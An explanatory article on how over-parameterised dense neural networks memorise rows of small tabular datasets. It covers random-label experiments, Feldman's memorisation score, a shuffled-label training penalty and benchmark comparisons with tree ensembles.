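# Memorisation by over-parameterised neural networks on small tabular datasets, and when it harms prediction

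## What it means for a network to memorise rows of a table

A neural network memorises a row of a table when it predicts that row's label correctly if trained with the row, but incorrectly if trained without it. Dense neural networks can memorise every row of a small table, because they usually have far more parameters than the table has rows. They then reproduce whatever the table holds, including typing errors, highly unusual cases and exceptions to a misleading pattern. Memorisation can ruin a network's predictions on new rows, barely change them, or improve them, depending as much on the table as on the network.

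A small table has at most about ten thousand rows, and often only a few hundred. Suppose a bank has a table of 600 past loans, with 15 columns such as income, loan size and branch, and a label recording whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Predicting a category like this label is called classification, while predicting a quantity, such as the amount the bank lost, is called regression.

A dense network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes a prediction from a row one layer at a time. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last unit gives the probability of default. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the recorded labels, and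 gradient descent adjusts every weight and bias slightly to lower the loss, usually using one batch of rows at a time. One pass through all the rows is an epoch, and training often takes dozens or hundreds of epochs.

In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) used a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units on 116 tables. Half of those tables had 601 training rows or fewer, and the median number of columns was 15, so the bank's table is typical of them. With 15 columns, the network has 1,600 weights and biases in the first hidden layer, 10,100 in each of the other nine, and 101 in the output unit. That makes 92,601 parameters, about 154 for every loan, whereas a linear model of the same table would have 16. Such a network is over-parameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training row exactly. A model that fits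 every training label exactly, including the noise, interpolates the data.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A network needs few parameters to fit a table exactly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct rows with d columns. For the bank's table, that is 1,215 weights.

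The proof constructs the network directly. The 15 columns are combined into a weighted sum that is different for every row, and the rows are sorted by that sum. The hidden layer has one unit per row, with a bias that keeps the unit at zero for all earlier rows and switches it on just before its own. The first row therefore activates one unit, the second row two, and so on. The first unit's output weight is set to fit the first row, and each later unit's weight is set to correct the error that remains at its own row. These corrections don't change the output for earlier rows. The construction fails only when two rows match in every column but have different labels, in which case no model of any size could fit both.

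Even when weights that fit every label exist, gradient descent may not find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels no longer depended on the images, and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A dense network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 10.48% on test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but 52.39% on test images. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show whether a network predicts better than chance on new data. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted.

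The result unsettled theorists. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees similar errors on training data and new data when the set of available models is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the random-label runs contradict none of its theorems. The runs show that the theorems' conditions do not hold for these networks, which still predict well on natural images. Newer accounts attribute this to the training procedure favouring "simple" solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties this kind of simplicity to good prediction.

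In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 image networks on the same random labels, changing only the random starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, and their conflicting predictions became more confident as training went on. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both. When a network memorises random labels, its predictions on new data evidently depend to a large extent on its starting weights. These experiments all used images, whereas the 2n + d theorem holds for any rows of numbers.

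### Held-out rows and the measures

If a network can score perfectly on meaningless data, only rows kept out of training can show whether it predicts well. Practitioners therefore split a table into three parts. They use the training rows to set the weights, the validation rows to guide choices such as the number of layers or when to stop training, and the test rows only once, at the end. The validation and test rows have to be separate because anyone who tries fifty settings and keeps the best has partly fitted that choice to the validation rows. Error on the test rows estimates the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a new row from the same source. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error.

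This estimate is rough when the table is small. If the bank holds out 120 loans and a network gets 80% of them right, that figure has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points from random sampling alone. Experimenters can reduce the problem by repeating the split, or by cross-validation, in which each part of the table serves once as the test set.

Accuracy is the share of rows a model gets right. It can make a useless model look good when one class dominates. If 95% of borrowers repay, a model that always predicts repayment is 95% accurate. AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly picked defaulter than to a randomly picked repayer, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

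For regression, RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the target. Squaring means that one wild miss can dominate it. R² compares the model with a constant prediction:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. Despite the name, R² can be negative. Suppose three test loans lost 10, 12 and 14 thousand, and the model predicts 14, 12 and 10 thousand. The model's squared errors sum to 32, and predicting the mean gives a sum of 8, so R² is 1 − 32/8 = −3. A network that interpolates its training rows has an R² of 1 on them, however well or badly it predicts the test rows.

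All of these are averages over rows, and an average can hide a group for which the model fails. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the groups. If a model gets 3 of 90 ordinary loans wrong and 7 of 10 unusual ones, its average error is 10% and its worst-group error is 70%.

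### A memorisation score for a single row

None of these measures shows which rows a network has memorised. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied a definition that does. For row i of a training table:

score(i) = P(correct on row i, training with it) − P(correct on row i, training without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, mainly the starting weights. For example, a borrower with a high income and a small debt might nevertheless default. If 98 of 100 networks trained on all 600 loans predict that default, but only 5 of another 100 trained on the remaining 599 loans do, the score is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score passes a fixed threshold such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorised. For a more ordinary defaulter, the two figures might be 99 and 96, which gives a score of 0.03. The networks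 fit that row just as well, but they can usually predict its label from the other rows.

Feldman also showed that the score, averaged over rows and possible training tables, equals the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error (strictly, with test error measured after training on one row fewer). If a network interpolates the bank's table and errs on 20% of new loans, the average score should therefore be about 0.20, which could mean 120 loans memorised outright or more memorised in part. For regression, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in their survey *SoK*, replace "correct" in the definition with any measure of performance, such as the negative squared error on the row.

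In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that computing the score directly, to within 0.1 for every row, would take on the order of 60,000 training runs for 600 rows. They instead train each network on a random 70% of the data. Each run then contributes to every row's score, either as a run that included the row or as one that left it out, and 2,000 to 4,000 runs were enough for their image datasets. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which studies image networks in scientific fields, still uses the method, approximating the score by removing only the hardest 5% of training examples. On a small table, the shortcut will make more rows look memorised, because each network trains on 420 loans instead of 600 and has fewer similar loans to learn from.

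A network can memorise in this sense without overfitting. A model overfits when it follows the training rows so closely that it predicts new rows worse than a looser fit would. Suppose 10% of the bank's labels are noise that no column could predict, so that even the best possible model gets 10% of new loans wrong. A network that interpolates gets no training loans wrong and at least 10% of new ones wrong, so its gap is at least 10 points and its average score is at least 0.10, even if no model could predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it benign interpolation when a model fits the training data exactly and still predicts well.

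There is direct evidence that memorised examples can be useful, though it again comes from images. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores of 0.3 or more for about 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32% were removed.

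### What there is to memorise

Some of what a network memorises is label noise, the part of the recorded target that the columns cannot predict. For example, a clerk may tick the wrong box, or a creditworthy borrower may default after an accident that no column records. A network can also memorise outliers and rare rows. An outlier is a row whose values or target lie far from the rest, such as one with a millionaire's income or an income mistyped with three extra zeros. A rare row is correctly labelled but represents a kind of case that appears only once or a few times in the table, such as a bank's only loan to an oyster farm.

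All of these can earn high scores, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Comparing a row with similar rows helps to some extent. When a mislabelled loan sits among dozens of similar loans, their labels indicate the right one, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. When a row has no close matches, this comparison can't show whether it is an error, a useless outlier or the first example of a kind that will appear again. Feldman's long-tail theorem starts from that ambiguity.

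A network memorises other rows because of a misleading column elsewhere in the table. This problem is usually called spurious correlation, a term that covers two different things. One is coincidence. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how unrelated variables can show high correlations in a sample when there are many of them. With 60 rows and 100 uninformative columns, the strongest correlation with the target will typically be around 0.35, falling to about 0.11 with 600 rows.

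The other kind of correlation exists in the training data but fails elsewhere. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a well-known case in which a network for detecting pneumonia picked up on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of chest X-rays. The token's position differed between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, but Bell and Wang observe that such a correlation can still be useful, as when tides predict how bright the night will be because both follow the moon. For prediction, a column is spurious if its pattern does not hold where the model will be used.

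The branch column in the bank's table could be a spurious feature. If one branch did most of its lending just before a local factory closed, "branch" would predict default in these 600 loans but not in next year's. The minority rows are the loans whose outcome differs from the one the branch predicts. An over-parameterised network can rely on the branch for most loans and memorise these exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues describe.

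Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list both chance and unbalanced groups as sources of spurious correlations, but the two need different checks. Extra rows from the same source weaken a chance correlation, and held-out rows usually expose it. Neither helps with the branch column, because the held-out loans come from the same bank in the same years, so a model that relies on the branch will score well on them. Worst-group error, or data from elsewhere, can reveal this reliance.

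### Rival models and common remedies

The main competitors of dense networks on tables are built from decision trees, which sort rows by yes-or-no questions about their columns. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each with some randomness in its rows and questions, and averages their predictions. Each tree can fit the training rows closely, but different trees make different mistakes, so averaging removes many of them. Boosted trees, the standard strong method for tables, are small trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

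Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training rows. Weight decay penalises large weights, but it did not stop the dense networks of Zhang and colleagues from fitting random labels. Dropout randomly switches off some units at each training step so that the network cannot rely heavily on any one of them. Early stopping ends training when error on the validation rows stops falling. It relies on networks mostly learning shared patterns before they fit noisy examples, a tendency that *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports from many studies. How much these methods help on real tables has to be tested by experiment.

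An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, such as copies of one network with different starting weights. Averaging can cancel part of the error when the copies disagree about new rows, as Attri and Guth's networks did after memorising random labels.

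## A wide network that memorises small tables, and a penalty for fitting shuffled labels

Zhang and colleagues used random labels to show how much a network can memorise. In *Muddling Label Regularization*, Lounici, Meziani and Riu (2021) used them in training, through a loss function that penalises a network for being able to fit shuffled copies of a table's labels. They penalise this because a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them.

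They took the method apart on three regression tables. One describes 103 batches of concrete in 8 columns, another the toxicity of 546 chemicals in 34 columns, and the largest covers 8,760 hours of bicycle rentals in Seoul in 15 columns. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. On the concrete table that makes about 1.06 million parameters for 82 training rows. Lounici and colleagues split each table at random 100 times, held out 20% of the rows for testing, and added the parts of their method step by step:

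| Network | Mean R², single network | Mean R², average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.081 | −0.046 |
| Ridge regression on the last layer | 0.321 | 0.394 |
| Ridge and added noise | 0.323 | 0.400 |
| Ridge and shuffled-label penalty | 0.364 | 0.432 |
| Full method | 0.371 | 0.433 |

On average, the plain network predicted test rows slightly worse than if it had predicted the target's mean for every row. Lounici and colleagues blame memorisation, which they say happened almost instantly. Averaging ten plain networks hardly helped, so most of the error must have been common to all ten. Ridge regression produced by far the largest improvement, and the shuffled-label penalty added about 0.04 to that improvement.

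### From labels to fitted values

In an ordinary network, gradient descent sets the output weights along with all the others. Lounici and colleagues calculate the output weights with a formula instead. Let A be a matrix holding the outputs of the last hidden layer, with one row for each of the n training rows and one column for each of the 1,024 units. Let Y be the list of n labels. Ridge regression picks the output weights w that minimise

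‖Y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the squared error, and λ sets the price of large weights. The solution is w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying w by A gives the fitted values:

fitted values = HY, where H = A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ

H has n rows and n columns, and each row lists how much every label in the table contributes to one fitted value. If the bank wanted to predict its loss on each of its 600 loans, the 40th entry in the 40th row would show how much the fitted loss on loan 40 depends on the recorded loss on that loan. An entry near 1, with the rest of the row near 0, means that the network returns the recorded loss without using similar loans.

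Gradient descent still trains the hidden layers, and it adjusts λ at the same time, because the whole formula is differentiable. The hidden layers therefore learn outputs from which a ridge regression can predict the target. The starting value of λ matters a great deal. On the chemicals table, the test R² was −33 when λ started at 0.001, 0.42 when it started at 10, and 0.47 when the automatic rule used by Lounici and colleagues started it near 774.

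### The penalty on shuffled labels

The formula for H contains no labels, although the labels have shaped A through training. The same matrix therefore gives fitted values for any other list of labels with one more multiplication. Before training starts, Lounici and colleagues make 16 copies of the label column and shuffle each one. For the bank, this means randomly reassigning the 600 losses among the 600 loans. On average, only one loan per copy gets its own loss back, so the columns no longer predict the shuffled losses.

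Leaving the noise aside for the moment, the loss function is

loss = RMSE(Y, HY) + average over the 16 copies of |s − RMSE(Yₛ, HYₛ)|

where Yₛ is a shuffled copy and s is the error from predicting the mean for every row. The first term is the usual training error. The second is the penalty, which measures how far the network beats the mean on labels that nothing can predict.

Lounici and colleagues rescale the target to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes s equal to 1. A ridge fit to such labels never has a training error above 1, so the loss simplifies to

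loss = 1 − (error on shuffled labels − error on true labels)

Training thus widens the gap between the two errors. Two extreme cases show why the gap is a sensible target. If H is the identity matrix, HY equals Y, so the network fits the true labels perfectly, but it also fits every shuffled copy perfectly and incurs the full penalty of 1. A network with 1,024 units trained on 82 rows can come very close to this when λ is near zero. When λ is huge, H replaces every label with the mean. The penalty vanishes, but the network has learned nothing and its error on the true labels is 1, so the loss is the same as in the first case.

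A useful network does better than either. Suppose H keeps only a tenth of the independent patterns that a list of n labels can contain, and these account for 75% of the variation in the true labels. They will account for only about 10% of the variation in a shuffled copy, so the errors are √0.25 = 0.50 on the true labels and √0.90 ≈ 0.95 on the shuffled ones.

| H | Error on true labels | Error on shuffled labels | Penalty | Loss |
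|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a tenth of the patterns | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

If the true labels were noise, the patterns in the last row would account for about 10% of their variation too, and the loss would go back to about 1. An ordinary training error would still fall as the network fitted these labels.

The full method also adds noise to each list of labels before measuring the error. It draws a standard normal random number for every row, collects these in a list ξ, and adds (I − H)ξ to the labels. The noise is strongest in the patterns that the last layer represents poorly. If the network memorises everything, H is the identity, so I − H is zero and the loss stays at 1. If it learns nothing, H returns only the mean and the loss rises from 1 to about 1.83. At these extremes, the noise therefore penalises learning nothing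 rather than memorising, although Lounici and colleagues present it as a further guard against memorisation. In the ablation it added less than 0.01 to R², and doubling its size made training diverge.

### Where the penalty helped

Separate runs on each table show that the benefit of the penalty was concentrated on the smallest:

| Table | Training and test rows | R² without shuffled copies | R² with 1 copy | R² with 16 copies |
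|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 103 | 0.252 | 0.331 | 0.347 |
| Chemicals | 546 | 0.460 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Bicycles | 8,760 | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.814 |

On the concrete table, a single shuffled copy supplied most of the gain. More than 16 copies made almost no difference on any table.

With 16 copies, the three scores average 0.545, but the figure in the ablation is 0.371 for what should be the same model on the same tables, and this difference is unexplained. The penalty gives a similar gain in both sets of runs (0.035 and 0.048 on average), so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than the absolute R² values.

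With the full method in place, widening the layers from 16 units to 1,024 raised R² on all three tables, so size in itself was not the problem. On the concrete table, R² rose from 0.184 to 0.344. At 4,096 units, the concrete and chemicals scores fell slightly, while the bicycle score kept rising.

The concrete table also shows how unreliable a small validation set can be. Lounici and colleagues stopped training at whichever of up to 200 steps had the best validation score. With about 20 validation rows or fewer, the chosen networks averaged an R² of 0.484 on the validation rows and 0.347 on the test rows.

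### The 32-table benchmark

Lounici and colleagues then compared their networks with other families of models on 16 regression tables and 16 classification tables. All but four of these had 10,000 rows or fewer. They used ten random splits per table and reported the best method from each family:

| Family | Regression: average rank | Regression: mean R² | Classification: mean accuracy | Classification: mean AUC |
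|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with the shuffled-label penalty | 2.5 | 0.744 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Boosted trees | 2.7 | 0.726 | 0.889 | 0.918 |
| Random forests | 3.5 | 0.724 | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary networks | 4.3 | not given | 0.565 | 0.843 |
| Trivial baseline | 8.9 | −0.023 | 0.593 | 0.499 |

The new method ranked first in regression. In classification it came second to boosted trees by average rank, only just ahead of random forests.

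The new method's lead in regression is narrow, and the set-up favoured it in some respects. Every rival ran on its default settings, while the best of the new models was usually an ensemble of 20 networks. Three of the 16 regression tables also contained the same 103 batches of concrete with different targets, so one very small dataset was counted three times.

The ordinary networks' results are more worrying because their classification accuracy, 0.565, was lower than that of a baseline that uses only class frequencies, even though their AUC was 0.843. A model that ranks rows this well should normally beat the baseline with a reasonable cut-off between the classes. Most likely, the networks' scores were sound and the step that converted them to classes was badly configured. Their accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how memorisation affects a network.

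In regression, ordinary networks usually did respectably but occasionally failed completely. In 72.5% of cases they achieved at least 90% of the best R² that any method reached, but Lounici and colleagues could not give a meaningful mean R² because some values were aberrant. Either memorisation or unstable training can cause such failures.

The same doubt applies to the plain network in the ablation. Its average of −0.081 includes the bicycle table, where the network with ridge and noise but no penalty reached 0.82. If the plain network scored even 0.6 there, it averaged −0.42 on the other two tables. Otherwise, it also did badly on the bicycle table, where memorisation is a less convincing explanation because there are 8,760 rows.

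### A fairer comparison a year later

The ordinary network did much better in *AdaCap*, the follow-up by Lounici, Meziani and Riu (2022). This time they gave it dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs within a batch to keep training stable. They trained their own networks without either, and simplified their method to use a single shuffled copy. The benchmark grew to 44 tables, 28 of them with fewer than 1,000 rows.

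On the 26 regression tables, the average RMSE, in standard deviations of the target, was 0.4230 for the ordinary network and 0.4233 for the same kind of network with the penalty. The penalty therefore did about as well as two standard techniques on a plain dense network. It helped more with some other designs. For example, it cut the error of a self-normalising network, whose activation function is meant to keep each layer's outputs on a steady scale, from 0.4260 to 0.4147. CatBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, scored 0.4221.

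Averaging networks narrowed that advantage. On the 15 smallest regression tables, an ensemble of ten self-normalising networks had an RMSE of 0.3322 with the penalty and 0.3374 without it, while an ensemble of ten CatBoost models had 0.3610. Most of the lead over boosted trees in this comparison therefore came from using an ensemble of networks rather than from the penalty.

Lounici and colleagues left the method's classification scores out of the main results because it "under-performs vastly" against regular networks. This is hard to reconcile with the method's second place in 2021, even allowing for the changes to it. After 2022, the case for using the penalty on tables rests on regression results.

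The follow-up also gave a theoretical reason to expect the penalty to work. Lounici and colleagues proved that, for ridge regression on a linear problem, the gap between the errors on true and shuffled labels tracks the true prediction error, up to a constant. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about the columns, and the result holds only when the signal is neither too weak relative to the noise nor so strong that regularisation is pointless. In a simulation with 100 rows and 80 columns, they used the gap to choose λ and got a test RMSE of 0.7128. Ten-fold cross-validation gave 0.7221, and the best possible λ gave 0.7061.

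This is attractive for a small table because computing the gap requires no held-out rows. But the theorem treats the columns as fixed. In a network, the inputs to the ridge regression come from hidden layers already fitted to the labels, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

### The same idea on images

Both benchmarks come from the method's inventors. The closest thing to an outside test is *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026), which uses images and text. Becker, Konrad and colleagues seem to have reached the idea independently, since they write that they know of no earlier method that penalises memorisation itself.

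Each training example has a fixed random label in addition to its real one. The main network trains on the real labels, while an extra output layer is trained to predict the random label from the last hidden layer. The random labels are unrelated to the content of the images, so the extra layer can succeed only if the hidden outputs identify individual training examples. Its accuracy therefore measures memorisation. On ImageNet it reached about 70%, even though the main network had never trained on the random labels. The extra layer failed when the main network still had its random starting weights.

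Becker and colleagues then used their gauge of memorisation as a penalty. On the full ImageNet dataset, suppressing memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, and it helped substantially when labels were deliberately corrupted. But test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. On reduced versions of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, although the networks memorised more. When some classes had few examples, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn the classes with fewer than 80.

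This is close to the opposite of what Lounici and colleagues found, since their penalty helped most on the table with the fewest rows. The difference may arise because image collections contain many rare but genuine kinds of example, which a network has to memorise to get right, while a target such as the behaviour of wet concrete varies smoothly with its ingredients. Noise in the concrete data is another possible explanation, because suppressing memorisation helps when labels are wrong, but it seems less likely because the penalty did best on tables with little noise in the 2022 benchmark. No experiment in these studies shows which explanation is correct.

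Becker and colleagues also found that a penalty on the last layer partly moved memorisation to earlier layers. The random labels became harder to read from the final layers of their ImageNet network and easier to read from layers 2 to 6. The penalty for tables also acts on the last layer, so a low score there does not necessarily mean that the whole network has stopped memorising.

The random-label gauge and Feldman's memorisation score measure different things, and the correlation between them across the images of CIFAR-100 was only 0.08. Suppose the bank's table holds two nearly identical loans that both defaulted. Each has a low Feldman score, because a network trained without one can predict its default from the other. The hidden layers may still produce outputs different enough to distinguish the two loans, and the gauge detects that difference.

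### Counting the wrong labels a dense network learns

A more direct gauge is to corrupt some labels on purpose and count how many of the wrong ones the network reproduces. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, did this with a dense network of two hidden layers and 669,706 parameters. Their data were the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the architecture matches the one used on tables but the data do not. They replaced a chosen share of the labels with a random wrong digit and trained for 200 epochs:

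| Labels corrupted | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | none to reproduce |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96% |

The network learned the digits well before it memorised the wrong labels. With 40% of labels corrupted, it still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images after five epochs. It began memorising the wrong labels around epoch 10 to 12 and had memorised half of them by about epoch 20. Test accuracy had already peaked by epoch 6. With clean labels, training for 200 epochs did almost no harm.

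A raw count of reproduced errors can mislead, because a network sometimes gives the wrong label by ordinary mistake. In one set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels to the next digit up. After a single epoch the network reproduced 21% of the wrong labels, but 19% would have matched even if its predictions did not depend on which images had been corrupted. They correct for this with

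corrected share = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

which here gives about 2%. The correction would matter a great deal on a table with two classes. Suppose the bank flips 60 labels and its network reproduces 36 of them, or 60%. If the network gets 20% of loans wrong anyway, about 12 of the 60 would match by chance, and the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 50%.

Baygorrea and Gomes also measure memorisation as information, which needs no such correction. They divide the information in the predictions about the training examples into parts. One part is information about the true digit. Another is information about the recorded label beyond what the true digit provides, and this part reflects memorised noise. With 40% of labels corrupted, the predictions on the training images held almost twice as much information about the noise (0.627) as about the digits (0.325) after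 200 epochs, on a scale where 1 is the most that a prediction among ten digits can carry. On test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, the noise part stayed close to zero, as expected, because the network had no chance to memorise those labels.

The choice of false labels also matters. When Baygorrea and Gomes shuffled all the labels, as Lounici and colleagues do with their copies, test accuracy was 10.1%, or chance. When they gave every image a wrong label instead, test accuracy fell to 0.5%. Labels that are always wrong still carry information, since each one rules out a digit, and the network learned to avoid the right answer. Shuffling is therefore the cleaner test. Still, Attri and Guth caution that a network fitting random labels does not necessarily store each example separately and may pick up real properties of the inputs.

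Because the network learned the digits first, stopping early with a good rule prevented most of the damage. Training to the end lowered test accuracy by 12 to 66 percentage points compared with the best epoch. Stopping at the best accuracy on 500 held-out images, whose labels were just as noisy, lost 0.5 points or less with up to 60% of labels corrupted, and 3.8 points with 80%. A rule called Label Wave needs no held-out data. It stops training when the share of training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next reaches its first low point. In its best configuration, it lost at most 1.1 points. A rule like this would be worth trying on a table with 600 rows, whose owner can't spare 500 for validation, though Baygorrea and Gomes tested it only on image collections a hundred times that size.

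## Deep networks that fit 116 small tables exactly and still predict well

Baygorrea and Gomes avoided most of the damage from wrong labels by stopping training early. Olson and colleagues instead trained deep networks on 116 tables for 200 epochs, continuing long after most of the networks had fitted every training row, and accuracy on new rows did not fall sharply.

The tables are all classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection hosted by the University of California, Irvine. They cover subjects such as farming, credit scoring and medicine, and many have noisy labels or one dominant class. Half have between 208 and 2,201 rows, and the largest has 67,557.

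Olson and colleagues used the same ten-layer network on every table and did no tuning. The network had about 155 parameters per row on a typical table. Without regularisation, it usually reached 100% training accuracy after about two dozen epochs. They also trained a version with dropout, which switched off 15% of the units at each step, and a random forest of 500 trees.

The unregularised network was less accurate than the forest on 72 of the 116 tables, and its average accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower. Dropout cut the average gap to 1.5 points. Both gaps are statistically significant, but the difference between the two networks is not. The unregularised network came closest to the forest on tables with little label noise, and dropout helped most where the forest scored between 75% and 85%. Both patterns suggest that fitting noise reduced accuracy somewhat. The gap varied widely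 between tables. On monks-2, an artificial logic problem, the network scored 90.3% and the forest 62.9%, which is worse than always predicting the more common class (65.0%).

NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer objected that the networks were statistically inferior to the forests and called the absence of a collapse "a rather weak finding". Another thought the work confirmed only that a suitable deep network doesn't have to overfit a small table.

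Using a random forest as the comparison further weakens the finding. Its trees also fit their training rows very closely, so the experiment mostly compares two kinds of model that memorise. It shows that memorisation did not ruin the network's predictions, but not how much accuracy the network lost by memorising. Measuring that loss would require a similar network that does not fit the noise. The dropout network comes closest, and it gained less than one point.

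### Noise fitted in small patches

To show how a model can fit noise and still predict well, Olson and colleagues made a table with two columns, the coordinates of a point in a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. Points within 0.3 of the centre are always positive. The rest are negative, except for a random 15% that are labelled positive as noise. The training set is an even grid of 400 points, about 56 of which have noisy labels. The ten-layer network and a random forest both fitted all 400 labels, and they scored 85% and 84% on 10,000 new points.

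The best possible rule predicts positive inside the circle and negative outside it, so it errs only on the noise. The circle covers π × 0.3²/4 = 7.1% of the square, which makes the lowest possible error 0.15 × 0.929 = 13.9%.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, also fits all 400 labels. Outside the circle, it is wrong when exactly one of the new point and its neighbour is noisy. This happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time, so its overall error is about 23.7%, ignoring the edge of the circle.

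| Rule | Accuracy on new points | Fits all 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 86.1% | no |
| Ten-layer network | 85% | yes |
| Random forest | 84% | yes |
| Always negative | 79.0% | no |
| Nearest neighbour | about 76% | yes |

Fitting the noise therefore raised the network's error by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the nearest-neighbour rule. The network's score also gives a rough estimate of the size of the patches around the noisy points. If the network predicts positive on a share q of the area outside the circle, its error there is 0.15 + 0.7q. An overall error of 15% then implies that q is about 1.6%. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the noisy points would determine the prediction on 15% of that area, about nine times as much.

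This agrees with the plots, in which Olson and colleagues saw only small areas of wrong predictions around the noisy points. One of the reviewers found it hard to see from the same plots how either model could have overfitted more, but the nearest-neighbour rule, for example, overfits more than both.

All of this depends on the radius. Olson and colleagues give the lowest possible error as about 10%, which does not match their stated radius of 0.3. With 15% noise, a minimum error of 10% would need a radius of 0.65, and the nearest-neighbour rule would then score 83%, only 2 points below the network. If 0.3 was the squared distance from the centre, the minimum error would be 11.5% and the nearest-neighbour rule would score 80.5%. The network beats the nearest-neighbour rule in every version, but its noise patches are tiny only if the stated radius is right.

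### Sub-networks in the last layer

A random forest shrinks its noise patches by averaging trees that make different mistakes. Olson and colleagues propose that a deep network does something similar internally.

The last hidden layer has 100 units, and in a two-class task the sign of their weighted sum determines the class. Olson and colleagues split each unit's weight into several shares, one for each sub-network. Each sub-network uses the full network's hidden layers but only its own shares, so the sub-networks' sums add up to the full network's sum.

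Splitting every weight equally would produce identical copies of the full network, which would explain nothing. They therefore looked for shares that meet three conditions:

- The shares of each weight add up to the original weight.
- In each sub-network, a random half of the shares are zero.
- Each sub-network classifies every training row correctly.

Training has already fixed the outputs of the hidden units, so each condition is a linear equation or inequality in the shares. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can find a solution if one exists. For ten sub-networks and the bank's 600 loans, it would have to find 1,000 shares, 500 of them zero, that satisfy 100 equations and 6,000 inequalities.

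On the toy data, the program split the network into eight sub-networks. Each fitted all 400 training labels and scored between 79% and 82% on new points, hardly better than always predicting negative. The full network scored 85%. The average correlation between the sub-networks' errors was 60%, so they made many of the same mistakes but not all.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much averaging can help. If K predictions have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K times that of a single prediction. With K = 8 and ρ = 0.6, averaging removes 35% of the variance. Adding more sub-networks could never remove more than 40%, because the errors they share remain.

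Olson and colleagues repeated the exercise on two-class UCI tables with at least 500 rows, using ten sub-networks and 25 random splits of each table. The sub-networks' errors were weakly correlated on every table. On a table of tic-tac-toe positions, the correlation was about 0.25 and the full network beat its best sub-network. On a table of Australian credit applications, however, the best sub-network was 6% more accurate than the full network. That figure somewhat overstates the sub-network's advantage, because the best sub-network was picked by its test score.

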